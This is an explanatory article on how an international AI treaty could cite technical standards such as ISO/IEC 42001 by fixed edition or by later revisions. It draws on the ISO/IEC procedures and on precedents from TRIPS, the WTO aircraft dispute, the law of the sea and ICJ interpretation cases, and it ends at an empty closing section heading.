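# Static and dynamic reference to AI technical standards in an international agreement

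## What does it mean for a treaty to refer to a technical standard?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) can set out technical rules in its own articles. It can also name a technical standard that another body has already written and require the parties to apply it. Standards change, so the drafters must decide which version the parties are agreeing to. With a static reference, the parties agree to one published edition, identified by its year, and later revisions do not apply until the parties change the treaty or a list that belongs to it. With a dynamic reference, later revisions apply automatically.

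### Standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard sets out requirements, specifications, guidelines or characteristics that let people make, test or manage something consistently. Some standards fix the dimensions of an object, such as a shipping container, and others describe how an organisation should run itself. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that a user must meet before claiming conformity, while "should" marks advice.

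Two of the best-known publishers are the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1947. Governments did not set them up by treaty. *Using and referencing ISO and IEC standards to support public policy*, their guide for policy makers, describes both organisations as independent, non-governmental and not-for-profit. Each country has one member and one vote in each organisation. That member may be a public agency, a private association or a mixture, and its position is not necessarily its government's. The American member, ANSI, is a private non-profit, whereas the Chinese member, SAC, is part of the state administration.

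ISO and IEC develop AI standards through SC 42, a subcommittee of their joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1. SC 42 first met in April 2018. It has an American chair, and its working groups have Canadian, American, Irish, Japanese and Chinese convenors (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that people most often propose for an AI treaty. This is a management system standard, which covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and assesses risk, rather than what its products may do.

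All of these standards are voluntary. A company that ignores ISO/IEC 42001 breaks no law unless a statute or treaty brings the standard into law. For decades, ISO and IEC have encouraged governments to do this. Guide 15 (ISO/IEC, 1977) offered the two bodies' procedures to intergovernmental organisations that wanted to use "the principle of reference to standards". ISO and IEC have since withdrawn Guide 15, but the policy makers' guide continues this effort.

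### How ISO and IEC make a standard

A dynamic reference is in effect a reference to a procedure. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out that procedure. According to a circular from ISO (2026), this edition applies from 5 October 2026 and replaces the separate supplements that ISO, IEC and JTC 1 previously kept.

Work on a standard starts with a proposal, which the committee's participating national bodies (its "P-members") vote on, normally over twelve weeks. The proposal needs support from two-thirds of those voting, and in a larger committee at least five of the supporters must also promise to provide experts. A working group then writes a draft, which circulates as a committee draft for at least eight weeks of comment. The aim at this stage is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important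 part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and the ISO/IEC Directives state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The committee's leadership decides whether consensus exists.

Next comes the national vote. The draft goes to all national bodies, including those outside the committee, for twelve weeks. It passes if it meets both of these tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
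- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. The second test can be harder to pass. Suppose 30 P-members vote 21 to 9 in favour. The draft passes the first test with 70% support but fails the second because 30% of the votes are against it. If six national bodies from outside the committee also vote yes, the opposition falls to 9 out of 36, exactly one-quarter, and the draft passes.

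If the committee wants no technical changes after this vote, ISO and IEC publish the standard. Otherwise, the committee can put a final draft to a six-week vote under the same two tests, and no further technical changes are allowed. A project that has not reached this approval stage within 36 months loses its place in the programme, unless the committee obtains one extension of up to twelve months.

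ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates how long it can take to develop a standard. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's meeting record, SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management system standard in October 2019, accepted a justification study in April 2020 and approved the project plan in October 2020. The first edition is dated 2023.

Some documents with ISO/IEC numbers have not gone through these votes. A Technical Specification, which committees use for subjects still under development, needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting but no general enquiry vote. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority and lasts at most six years. A Technical Report is not allowed to contain requirements, so a treaty clause obliging companies to "comply with" one would not require them to do anything.

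### Revision, amendment and withdrawal

Under the new Directives, each document has a stability date, until which the committee expects to leave it unchanged. For a first edition of an International Standard, this date is at most five years after publication. Before then, the committee must decide whether to confirm, change or withdraw the document. Each confirmation can add up to twelve years, and the committee may confirm a document any number of times. ISO will replace the older "systematic review" with this system from 1 May 2027.

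The stability date is a forecast, and treaty drafters should not rely on it too heavily. A committee may start a revision at any time or bring the date forward.

ISO and IEC standards change mainly through revisions and amendments. A revision opens the whole document to change and leads to a new edition with a new year in its number. An amendment changes only particular passages, and the rest is closed to comment. ISO and IEC normally publish an amendment separately from the existing edition, so the year in the standard's number stays the same. The drafting and voting stages are the same as for a new standard, except that a committee decision replaces the opening ballot on the proposal. An edition can have up to two amendments, and developing a third requires a new edition.

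Corrections are a level below these. They fix accidental errors or ambiguities that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use. ISO and IEC issue a corrected version of the same edition, so two copies of "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" could differ slightly in wording. A treaty with a static reference would ideally state that corrections apply.

There is also a faster route for updating documents that need frequent modification. The committee can ask for a maintenance agency, and the management board can delegate some authority over updates to that agency. A treaty that refers dynamically to such a document therefore also adopts the changes the agency makes.

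### The forms of reference

ISO/IEC Guide 2 is the official ISO and IEC vocabulary for references to standards. *References to standards in regulations*, from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), sets out the terms. Under a dated reference, later revisions of the standard do not apply unless the legislator changes the regulation. Under an undated reference, later revisions apply without any change to the regulation. A general reference covers all the standards of a particular body or field without naming them individually.

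According to HZN, one advantage of referring to standards is that technological progress then requires changes only to the standards, not to the regulations. This is true only of undated references, since updating a dated reference means changing the regulation.

The policy makers' guide distinguishes direct references, where the legal text names the standard, from indirect ones. A listed reference is indirect because the treaty points to an official list of accepted editions, which the parties can change without changing the treaty. The wording of these forms differs only slightly, as the model sentences below show.

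| Form | Model treaty sentence | When ISO and IEC publish a new edition |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | "Each Party shall require developers to conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023." | The 2023 edition still applies. |
| Dated, "as amended" | "Each Party shall require developers to conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, as amended." | The 2023 edition still applies, with its amendments. |
| Undated | "Each Party shall require developers to conform to ISO/IEC 42001." | The new edition probably applies, but a party could dispute it. |
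| "Latest edition of" | "Each Party shall require developers to conform to the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001." | The new edition applies. |
| Listed | "Each Party shall require developers to conform to a standard on the list adopted by the Conference of the Parties." | Nothing changes until the Conference changes the list. |

Some of these sentences are unclear about amendments. ISO and IEC treat an amendment as a partial revision, so a plain dated reference leaves amendments out. Adding "as amended" includes them, but the phrase could mean only the amendments that existed when the parties signed or every later one as well, and the drafters should say which. "Latest edition of" covers new editions but not amendments, because an amendment is not an edition. To include them, a treaty could copy the stock sentence ISO and IEC use in their own standards, under which the latest edition applies,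 including any amendments, where one standard cites another without a date.

Undated references are the most likely to cause a dispute. In the ISO and IEC vocabulary they are dynamic by definition, and Electropedia's *undated reference* (2013), the entry in IEC's online dictionary, repeats the Guide 2 wording. But that definition concerns regulations, and a standards body's dictionary does not bind the parties to a treaty. A government that dislikes a new edition could argue that it agreed to the text that existed when it signed. Whether an undated reference is dynamic therefore depends on the rest of the treaty and on how a tribunal reads it. Drafters who want a dynamic reference have no good reason not to say so in the treaty.

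ISO and IEC also advise in the guide that dated references give certainty, because everyone can know exactly which text applies, but can become obsolete where technology moves fast. AI is such a field. They add that a reference to a single clause should always be dated. If a treaty required developers to carry out the impact assessment in "clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001" without giving the edition's date, and the next edition used that number for something else, the duty would change by accident.

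### Compulsory standard or sufficient standard

Apart from the date, a drafter has to decide how strongly the reference binds. An exclusive reference makes compliance with the standard the only way to meet the legal requirement. An indicative reference, which lawyers also call a "deemed-to-satisfy" provision, accepts compliance with the standard but allows other ways to meet the requirement.

An exclusive clause might read: "Developers shall manage the risks of their AI systems in conformity with ISO/IEC 42001:2023." An indicative clause would state the duty in the treaty's own words and then cite the standard: "Developers shall manage the risks of their AI systems. A developer that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 meets this duty."

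HZN presents date and strength as separate choices that can be combined in any way, but the combinations carry different risks. Under an exclusive dynamic reference, a new edition changes what every developer must do. Under an indicative dynamic reference, a developer who objects to the new edition can still show compliance by other means. The risk in that case is that the committee weakens the standard, which would give developers an easier way to satisfy the treaty without any government having agreed to it.

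### Consent to a treaty and to its amendment

The choice between static and dynamic reference matters legally because treaties depend on States' consent. The default rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties. The United States signed it but has not ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. A treaty is a written agreement between States under international law, and Article 2 describes ratification, acceptance, approval and accession as the acts by which a State establishes its consent to be bound. Article 39 allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 gives every party the right to take part in negotiating an amendment to a multilateral treaty, but under Article 40(4) the amendment does not bind a party that does not join it. Article 41 lets some of the parties modify the treaty among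 themselves if the treaty allows or does not prohibit this, and if the change neither harms the other parties' rights nor defeats the treaty's purpose.

Suppose forty States ratify an AI treaty with a static reference to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and thirty of them later ratify an amendment that substitutes a newer edition. The new edition then applies among those thirty, while the 2023 edition still applies between any of them and the ten that did not ratify the amendment. A State that joins afterwards is normally bound by the new edition in its dealings with the thirty and by the 2023 edition in its dealings with the ten. This is awkward for a rule meant to hold all developers to one standard. However, the Convention's amendment rules apply only where a treaty does not provide otherwise, so the drafters can write a quicker procedure of their own.

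A dynamic reference avoids the problem because when ISO and IEC publish a new edition, the content of the duty changes without an amendment to the treaty. Each State consents once, at ratification, to editions that nobody has written yet. Its national standards body will have a vote on them, but that body might not represent the government, and the other national bodies can outvote it.

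## How have earlier treaties referred to outside rules that change?

Two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements that took effect on the same day in 1995 refer to outside texts in opposite ways. The agreement on intellectual property refers to dated texts, while the agreement on subsidies follows an outside text as it changes. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) refers to outside rules without naming or dating them.

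### TRIPS and the dated conventions

The WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS, 1994) sets minimum protection for patents, copyright, trademarks and similar rights. Much of this law already existed in the Paris Convention, which covers patents and trademarks, and the Berne Convention, which covers literary and artistic works. Governments had revised both conventions several times, so the drafters had to choose which version of each to refer to.

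Under Article 2.1 of the TRIPS Agreement, members "shall comply with" Articles 1 to 12 and Article 19 "of the Paris Convention (1967)". Article 9.1 does the same for Articles 1 to 21 of "the Berne Convention (1971)" and its Appendix, except for authors' moral rights under Article 6bis. A footnote specifies that the Paris Convention (1967) means the Stockholm Act of 14 July 1967, and the Berne Convention (1971) means the Paris Act of 24 July 1971. This helps avoid confusion, because revisions are named after the cities where governments signed them, and the "Paris Act" is a version of the Berne Convention.

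Article 2.2 omits the years. It provides that nothing in the main parts of TRIPS "shall derogate from existing obligations" that members have to each other under the Paris and Berne Conventions. Citing a single year would have been too narrow, because the article is meant to preserve existing obligations under any version of the conventions. The same footnote defines the names with and without years separately, so the drafters could use both in one treaty without confusion.

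If the parties to the Berne Convention revised it, duties under TRIPS would not change until WTO members amended TRIPS itself. But even a dynamic reference to "the latest version of the Berne Convention" would not have covered the copyright treaty that governments adopted in 1996 for the digital age, because they wrote it as a separate agreement instead of a revision. The same could happen with AI standards if ISO and IEC put important new requirements in a separately numbered document and left ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged.

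### The subsidies agreement and the successor undertaking

The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting. Annex I lists examples, and item (k) covers export credits, which are loans or interest payments that governments use to help foreign customers buy their countries' exports. Since 1978 a group of mostly rich countries has limited these credits through an arrangement at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The second paragraph of item (k) exempts credits that follow the arrangement's interest rate rules.

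Item (k) refers to the OECD arrangement without naming it, as "an international undertaking on official export credits" to which at least twelve of the agreement's original members were parties on 1 January 1979, "or a successor undertaking which has been adopted by those original ...". A country outside the arrangement can also use the exemption if it applies the interest rate rules in practice. This reference is indicative, meaning that no WTO member has to follow the OECD's terms, but a member whose credits follow them is safe from a claim that those credits are prohibited export subsidies.

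### The Brazil aircraft dispute

The bracketed words became important in a long dispute between Brazil and Canada, the home countries of the aircraft makers Embraer and Bombardier. The WTO panel report *Brazil* (2001) describes the history. Under a programme called PROEX, Brazil paid part of the interest on loans for exported regional aircraft. In August 1999, after Canada complained, the WTO's members told Brazil to withdraw these subsidies within 90 days. Brazil revised the programme, but a panel and then the WTO's Appellate Body found the revision inadequate. In December 2000 the WTO authorised Canada to take countermeasures worth C$344.2 million a year.

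Brazil revised PROEX again that month. The government could still pay up to 2.5 percentage points of a loan's annual interest, but the rate for regional aircraft could no longer fall below a minimum that the OECD publishes every month. Canada, which had not yet imposed the countermeasures, challenged Brazil's compliance at the WTO for a second time. It used Article 21.5 of the WTO's dispute rules, the procedure for deciding whether a losing country has complied. Brazil relied on the item (k) exemption for the first time.

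The two governments disagreed about which version of the OECD text applied. Brazil argued for the 1992 version, which was current when the WTO agreements took effect on 1 January 1995. Canada argued for the 1998 version, which was current when the panel sat. The choice was less urgent for Brazil because it had promised in its first submission, which the WTO published with the report, to show that its payments complied with both.

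Brazil's textual argument rested on the tense of "has been adopted". It read the present perfect as referring to the moment when the agreement took effect, which would leave out anything adopted later. The WTO panel agreed that the tense points to a present, but held that it is the present of the governments that have to apply the agreement, and not that of its drafters. It gave several reasons:

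- The text does not limit successors to those that existed in 1995. The 1992 version already existed during the negotiations, and the drafters could simply have named it.
- The exemption applies if a member "is a party" to the undertaking. On Brazil's reading, a country that joined after 1995 could not have used it, which the drafters can hardly have wanted.
- The words "has been adopted" still have a function on Canada's reading, because they exclude drafts and proposals.
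- An earlier subsidies code of 1979 used almost identical words at a time when the OECD arrangement had no successor. There, the phrase could only have looked forward.

Both the 1992 and the 1998 versions were successors to the original arrangement, and the panel applied the 1998 version because it was the most recent one adopted. It reasoned that if governments could choose among successors, complainants would pick the strictest and defendants the most generous, and nobody would know which rule applied.

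Brazil's more serious objection was that, on Canada's reading, the participants in the arrangement could change an exemption that affected every WTO member, even though most members could not join the OECD. The participants might exempt their own practices and leave out those of poorer countries, without notifying the WTO. Brazil argued that this would let them "perpetually legislate on behalf of the overwhelming majority of the membership" and bypass the WTO's amendment procedure.

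The panel accepted that the participants could change the exemption without the other members' consent and could conceivably abuse that power. However, under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, Brazil needed to show that the result was "manifestly absurd or unreasonable", and the panel thought the drafters could have had sensible reasons for it. The OECD participants had more expertise in export credits, and freezing the exemption would have made little sense while the arrangement was still developing. No one had bypassed the amendment procedure either, because all the members had agreed to item (k). The panel noted that if the participants did abuse their position, other members could seek to renegotiate item (k). That is a weak remedy, because the countries benefiting from the abuse would have to agree to end it.

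The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, supported Canada on this point and called the clause a "dynamic reference". In its submission, published in the WTO's *Submissions of Third Parties* (2001), it pointed out that other WTO agreements also rely on texts written by small groups. For example, the agreements on food safety and technical barriers to trade require members to base their measures on international standards where these exist. The comparison is limited, since those agreements let a member depart from a standard for good reason. The European Communities also had an interest in the outcome, as it belonged to the group whose power Brazil was questioning.

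The WTO panel rejected Brazil's argument about which version of the rules applied, but ruled in its favour because the revised programme, as written, allowed Brazil to make payments that complied with the 1998 rules. Canada remained free to challenge particular payments later. Neither side appealed, and the WTO's members adopted the report in August 2001.

Item (k) refers only to the "interest rates provisions" of the arrangement, a phrase that the OECD text itself did not use. Brazil read the phrase narrowly, while the United States thought it covered all the arrangement's terms. The panel limited it to rules that deal directly with interest rates, but held that "conformity" with those rules also required obeying the rules that support them, such as minimum cash payments and maximum repayment periods. A treaty that required developers to follow "the risk assessment provisions of ISO/IEC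 42001" would be open to the same dispute.

The dispute also raised the question of which date determines the applicable version. The United States argued that a credit should comply with the version in effect on the day the government grants it. The panel referred to the latest version adopted before item (k) is "considered", which could mean the time of the dispute. These tests could give different answers for a loan granted in 1997 and challenged in 1999. The panel did not have to resolve this because Brazil had not yet made any aircraft payments under the new programme. The issue would be harder to avoid under an AI treaty, because a developer might train a model under one edition of a standard and face an inspection after the next is published.

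In 2007, Brazil joined the group that writes the OECD's aircraft credit rules. This resolved part of its own objection, but the objection still applies to WTO members outside the group. These rules can change quickly. The OECD's *Sector Understanding on Export Credits for Civil Aircraft* (2018) took effect that July and replaced a version from October 2017.

### "Generally accepted" rules in the law of the sea

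The Law of the Sea Convention has another way of dealing with the danger that a small group will rewrite the rules, which is to refer to rules that are "generally accepted". Article 94 makes the flag State, the country that registers a ship, responsible for the ship's construction, equipment and crew, and requires it to "conform to generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices". Article 211 requires a flag State's pollution laws to "at least have the same effect" as "generally accepted international rules and standards" established through "the competent international organization or general diplomatic conference". Lawyers usually take the organisation to be the International Maritime Organization (IMO), though these articles do not name it.

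In Article 211, the formula sets a minimum for flag States and a maximum for coastal States. Flag States may be stricter than the generally accepted rules but not more lenient. Coastal States that regulate pollution from foreign ships in their exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from shore, may normally go no further than those rules. When the international rules become stricter, both limits rise without an amendment to the Convention.

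The reference is dynamic, but a new rule counts only once it is "generally accepted", so a handful of governments cannot change the duties of all the others by adopting a text among themselves. Brazil would have had less reason to complain if item (k) had contained such a test. But the Convention does not define general acceptance, and lawyers disagree about whether a rule must have become customary law, which binds States without a treaty, or whether wide ratification or practice is enough. A State that has rejected an IMO convention may therefore still have to follow some of its rules.

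This uncertainty is manageable in shipping because governments have given the IMO a clear mandate, and its main safety and pollution conventions cover nearly all of the world's merchant tonnage. Those conventions also allow quick updates to technical rules through tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. AI has no comparable body. If a treaty required developers to follow "generally accepted international standards for AI safety", a reluctant party could argue that none exist yet. Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 might point to the national bodies that voted for it or the companies that hold certificates, but a tribunal would have no way under the treaty to decide how many are enough.

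### How tribunals read a text without a date

The hardest case is a treaty that names an outside text without a date or a word such as "successor" or "latest". A tribunal starts from Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, which gives treaty terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31 does not settle whether this is the meaning at signature or at the time of the dispute. Djeffal (2016), in *Static and Evolutive Treaty Interpretation*, traces discussion of this problem back to Gentili and Grotius in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

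Treaty terms are traditionally presumed to keep their original meaning. In 1952 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between States, interpreted the word "dispute" in American treaties with Morocco from 1787 and 1836 by asking what it had meant in those years. Judge Bedjaoui defended this approach in a 1997 opinion quoted in *Reflections on Time Elements in the International Law of the Environment* (Tanaka, 2013). In his view, the basis of interpretation remained a "fixed reference" to international law as it stood when the treaty was concluded. A tribunal that took this approach to an undated reference to a standard would probably choose the edition that existed when the parties concluded the treaty.

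The ICJ has since given more room to evolutive interpretation, in which the meaning of a term can change after signature. The leading case is *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009). An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of the San Juan river for "comercio" (commerce). Nicaragua argued that in 1858 this meant trade in goods, so the right did not cover Costa Rican boats carrying tourists. The Court looked to the parties' intentions in 1858, but inferred from their choice of words that they intended the meaning to develop. When parties use a generic term, knowing that its meaning is likely to change, in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration, the Court presumes that they wanted the term to evolve. It therefore held that commerce included carrying tourists. Binder's *Change and the Law of Treaties* likewise treats generic terms, sometimes together with long duration,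 as the usual sign that an evolutive reading is permissible.

The *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997) shows that such a reading may settle little in practice. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of locks on the Danube. In 1992 Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty, partly on the ground that new environmental law had made the project unacceptable. The ICJ rejected this argument. It held that the treaty "is not static, and is open to adapt to emerging norms", because three of its articles imposed broad duties to protect water quality, nature and fishing. Bedjaoui agreed, but saw this as an exception justified by the articles' "extremely vague terms". As Tanaka observes, the Court did not determine what the articles now required, but told the parties how to approach the question when they renegotiated. According to Binder, the case was still pending more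 than 25 years later because the parties had not agreed.

"ISO/IEC 42001" probably does not count as a generic term, because it names a document rather than a kind of activity, as "commerce" does. This helps a government that wants to keep to the edition it signed. The other side would reply that everyone involved knew that ISO and IEC revise their standards, and that a treaty of unlimited duration would be pointless if it relied on an obsolete edition. Both arguments are reasonable, so the parties could still dispute which edition applies.

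A closer precedent favours the dynamic reading. In 1996 an arbitration panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) considered whether Canada could charge high tariffs on certain American farm products. NAFTA and an earlier US–Canada agreement referred to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) without fixing a version, and the WTO agreements had since changed the GATT's rules on agriculture. The panel read "GATT" to mean the GATT as it had evolved into the WTO agreement, and ruled for Canada. But governments had negotiated those later rules, and all three NAFTA countries had accepted them. Governments do not negotiate and accept new editions of ISO standards in this way, so a tribunal might hesitate to apply the panel's reasoning to them.

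Later law can also affect an older treaty through Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, which requires interpreters to take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". Binder explains that this can include later rules as long as the treaty's wording leaves room for them. But the provision is of little help with technical standards, because ISO and IEC standards are not in themselves rules of international law. A new edition would count only if another treaty or customary law had already made it binding on the parties.

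The parties' own conduct might help more. If they all began applying a new edition, a tribunal could treat this as practice showing how they understood the reference. But Binder notes that this depends on practice involving all the parties, so a single party that kept objecting could defeat it. Binder also stresses the general limit the ICJ stated in 1950, that its duty is to interpret treaties, not to revise them.

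### Two opposite defaults for undated references

The ISO and IEC vocabulary treats undated references as dynamic, so people who work with standards may not realise that any of this is uncertain. Picard and Fremaux (2024), in *Technical standards*, a French reference article on standards and product development, write by contrast that when a European text or an international regulation cites a standard without a version, it means the version in force on the day the citing text was published. They report that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has rejected "sliding" references in French regulations, and add that letting a private body change binding rules in this way would be illegal.

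Suppose governments sign an AI treaty in 2027 that requires developers to conform to "ISO/IEC 42001", and a second edition appears in 2030. A company that still follows the 2023 edition would then be in breach on the ISO and IEC reading, but on the French reading it would remain compliant until the parties change the treaty. French officials could ratify this clause, and the experts who wrote the standard could support it, all in good faith, while disagreeing about which edition it requires.

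The French reading is harder to apply to treaties. A regulation has one publication date, but a treaty has a date of adoption, a date of entry into force and a further date for each State that joins later. If the 2027 treaty entered into force in 2031, after the second edition was published, "the version in force" could mean either edition, depending on which date a tribunal chose.

Either default could still influence a tribunal. Under Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention, a term can have a special meaning if the parties intended it, so a government could rely on the ISO and IEC definition if the negotiating record showed that the drafters had adopted it. The French view would then be evidence that at least one government might have understood the words differently.

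### Stating the rule in the treaty

Drafters can avoid these problems by stating in the definitions how to read an undated reference. TRIPS has its rule in a footnote. One sentence is enough to set a static default: "A reference in this Agreement to a standard without a year is to the edition in force on the date of adoption of this Agreement."

A dynamic default needs more care, because the Brazil dispute showed that a short phrase can leave many details open. A suitable clause could read: "A reference in this Agreement to a standard without a year is to the latest edition published at the time of the conduct in question, with its amendments, or to any standard that the publishing body has declared to replace it." The word "published" excludes drafts. "At the time of the conduct" settles the timing question that the WTO panel left unresolved, so a developer does not have to meet an edition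 published after it acted. The final words cover a replacement with a different number. They would not cover a new standard that ISO and IEC publish alongside the old one, as governments did with the 1996 copyright treaty. The parties would have to add such a standard themselves.

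## What does a treaty gain and lose by fixing one edition?

A treaty that names "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" avoids most disputes about undated references, because everyone can see which edition applies. Supporters of static reference can also argue that governments know what they are ratifying, every party takes on the same duties, inspectors test all developers against one text, and no outside committee can loosen a duty later. Some of these arguments weaken as the edition ages, and others depend on details of the standard that negotiators could easily overlook.

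### Knowing what the parties ratify

Before a parliament votes on a static reference, its advisers can read the whole edition and estimate what compliance would cost. With a dynamic reference they can do this only for the current edition and have to guess about later ones. This is probably the best argument for fixing the edition.

Getting hold of the text is harder than with a treaty, however, because ISO and IEC own the copyright in their standards and sell them. A typical example is ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on managing AI risks (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*, 2023). Its copyright notice forbids anyone to reproduce any part of it without written permission, so negotiators could not attach it to the treaty without first getting permission. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000 (*Risk management — Guidelines*, 2018), which costs 135 Swiss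 francs. Governments can easily afford that, but citizens and small developers would have to pay to read an international legal duty. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 backed a request in April 2023 to make ISO/IEC 22989, its standard on AI concepts and terms, freely available.

### Equal duties and a single text for inspectors

A static reference holds all parties to the same words, but not necessarily to the same level of safety. Users can adapt the advice in ISO/IEC 23894 to any organisation and its context. ISO/IEC 42001 is also flexible, and Dhiman (2026) points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that it leaves context, contracts or law to define which risks are high or unacceptable. Two developers could therefore both conform to the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 while accepting very different risks. A dynamic reference to the same standard would have the same weakness.

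Duties also become harder to keep equal once the parties start updating a static treaty, because developers in countries that have not ratified an amendment remain subject to the older text, possibly for years. Under a dynamic reference, updates apply to all parties at the same time. Dynamic reference is therefore better for keeping duties equal over a long period, unless the static treaty has a procedure that binds every party to an update simultaneously.

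Inspectors benefit more clearly from a fixed edition. If they examine a developer against the same edition in 2027 and 2030, a different result reflects a change in the developer's conduct, not in the test. But inspectors will probably rely partly on commercial certificates. According to Dhiman, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits. When ISO and IEC publish a new edition of a management system standard, certifiers usually give clients a transition period and then stop certifying against the old one, even if a treaty still refers to it. Developers would then hold certificates for an edition that the treaty does not recognise, and inspectors would have to check the older requirements themselves.

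### Protection from outside changes

A static reference prevents a committee from loosening a treaty duty by publishing a weaker edition. It also keeps out changes that the responsible committee did not write, which are a real possibility.

In September 2023, ISO's Technical Management Board, which supervises its committees, met in Brisbane and changed the common structure that all ISO management system standards follow. The change, recorded in ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2023* (2023), added the requirement that "The organization shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue" and a note that interested parties can have requirements related to climate change. Although some board members had raised concerns, the board told ISO's central secretariat to ensure that all existing standards of this type "are automatically amended without delay", instead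 of leaving each committee to revise its own standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 shares a common structure with the standards for quality management and information security, so the board could change its requirements in this way too. A plain dated reference would keep such an amendment out of a treaty, but the words "as amended" could let it in. The climate requirement is mild and adds a duty rather than removing one, so it is not evidence that ISO weakens its standards. It does mean that anyone assessing the risks of a dynamic reference should consider the boards above SC 42 as well as SC 42 itself.

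A static reference protects a treaty from later editions that weaken the rules, but it shuts out improvements just as effectively. It also does not help if the fixed edition was weak from the start, since the same outside committee wrote that edition.

### The documents behind a dated standard

Even a government that has read every page of a standard may not have read everything it is agreeing to. Most standards have normative references, which are other documents that a user must apply in order to meet the standard. Clause 2 of ISO/IEC 23894:2023 lists these, all with dates:

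- ISO 31000:2018, the general guidelines on risk management;
- ISO Guide 73:2009, a vocabulary of risk management;
- ISO/IEC 22989:2022, the standard on AI concepts and terms.

A treaty that required developers to follow ISO/IEC 23894:2023 would incorporate four documents, and each would stay fixed even after its publisher revised or replaced it.

Guide 73, ISO's *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2009), has aged the most. It was thirteen years old when ISO/IEC 23894 appeared in February 2023, and a newer vocabulary with the same title, ISO 31073 (2022), had been available for a year. In the introduction to ISO 31073, its drafters ask users to prefer its definitions for risks that organisations face. SC 42 cited the old guide anyway. The project already had an editor in October 2020, so the committee may have kept a citation it had written before ISO 31073 existed. ISO withdrew the guide in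 October 2023, eight months after ISO/IEC 23894 came out.

In practice ISO 31073 has superseded Guide 73, but ISO did not say so explicitly. Neither the resolution withdrawing the guide nor the foreword to ISO 31073 describes the new vocabulary as a replacement, and Standards New Zealand lists the guide as "withdrawn without replacement". If a treaty's reference updates only when the publishing body declares a replacement, a party could argue that ISO 31073 does not qualify.

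A reference still applies after the document it cites is withdrawn. A developer bound to ISO/IEC 23894:2023 would still have to take its definitions from the withdrawn guide, which the Estonian standards body lists at €89.37. The practical harm is probably small here, but definitions can affect what a duty covers. According to a note in ISO/IEC 23894, standards differ significantly even over the word "risk", and this often causes confusion. ISO 31000 and related standards use it for both good and bad deviations from an organisation's objectives, while some safety standards use it only for bad outcomes.

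The other two documents are changing as well. According to ISO's project entry for *Risk management — Guidelines*, a draft of the next edition of ISO 31000 was with the committee in March 2026. When that edition appears, ISO/IEC 23894:2023 will still rely heavily on the 2018 text. It copies that text's clause structure, and for several principles it offers "no specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018".

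ISO/IEC 22989 dates from July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. A draft amendment, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025), adds terms for generative AI. Voting on it closed in November 2025, and ISO/IEC had begun a second amendment in October 2025. ISO/IEC 23894:2023 cites the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 by date, so its reference will not include either amendment.

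A dynamic reference in the treaty would not solve this. "The latest edition of ISO/IEC 23894" means the 2023 edition until SC 42 publishes another, and the treaty cannot change the dated references inside that standard. Drafters can at least list every document in the chain, with its edition, in an annex. Parliaments would then know what to read, and the parties would notice when a publisher withdrew one of the documents.

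### One text with several dates

The year in a standard's number can also mislead. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, often adopt international standards unchanged but give the European version the year of adoption. ISO/IEC 42001:2023, for example, became EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. National bodies then republish the European version. BSI's *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026) confirms that the 2026 British version has no technical differences from the 2023 one, and invites customers who already hold the 2023 version and bought the new one by mistake to ask about a refund. The Estonian version, EVS's *Information technology* (2026), has been valid since 1 April 2026, and the German one, DIN's *Information technology* (2026), is dated August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) is also identical to the international text of 2023.

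Negotiators could make the same mistake as a standards body's customers. A treaty that cited "EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026" would look three years newer than one that cited ISO/IEC 42001:2023, but would require the same things. Under a static reference to the 2023 edition, an inspector might wrongly reject a certificate that names the European version. Under a dynamic reference, a party might claim that the 2026 version is the "latest edition" and that its developers need time to adjust to it. One sentence in the definitions would prevent these problems: "A regional or national standard that adopts an edition without technical change counts as that edition."

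Readers can also think a requirement is older than it is, because amending a standard doesn't change the year of its edition. To learn a requirement's age, they have to find out when the committee wrote it.

### The committee's own delay

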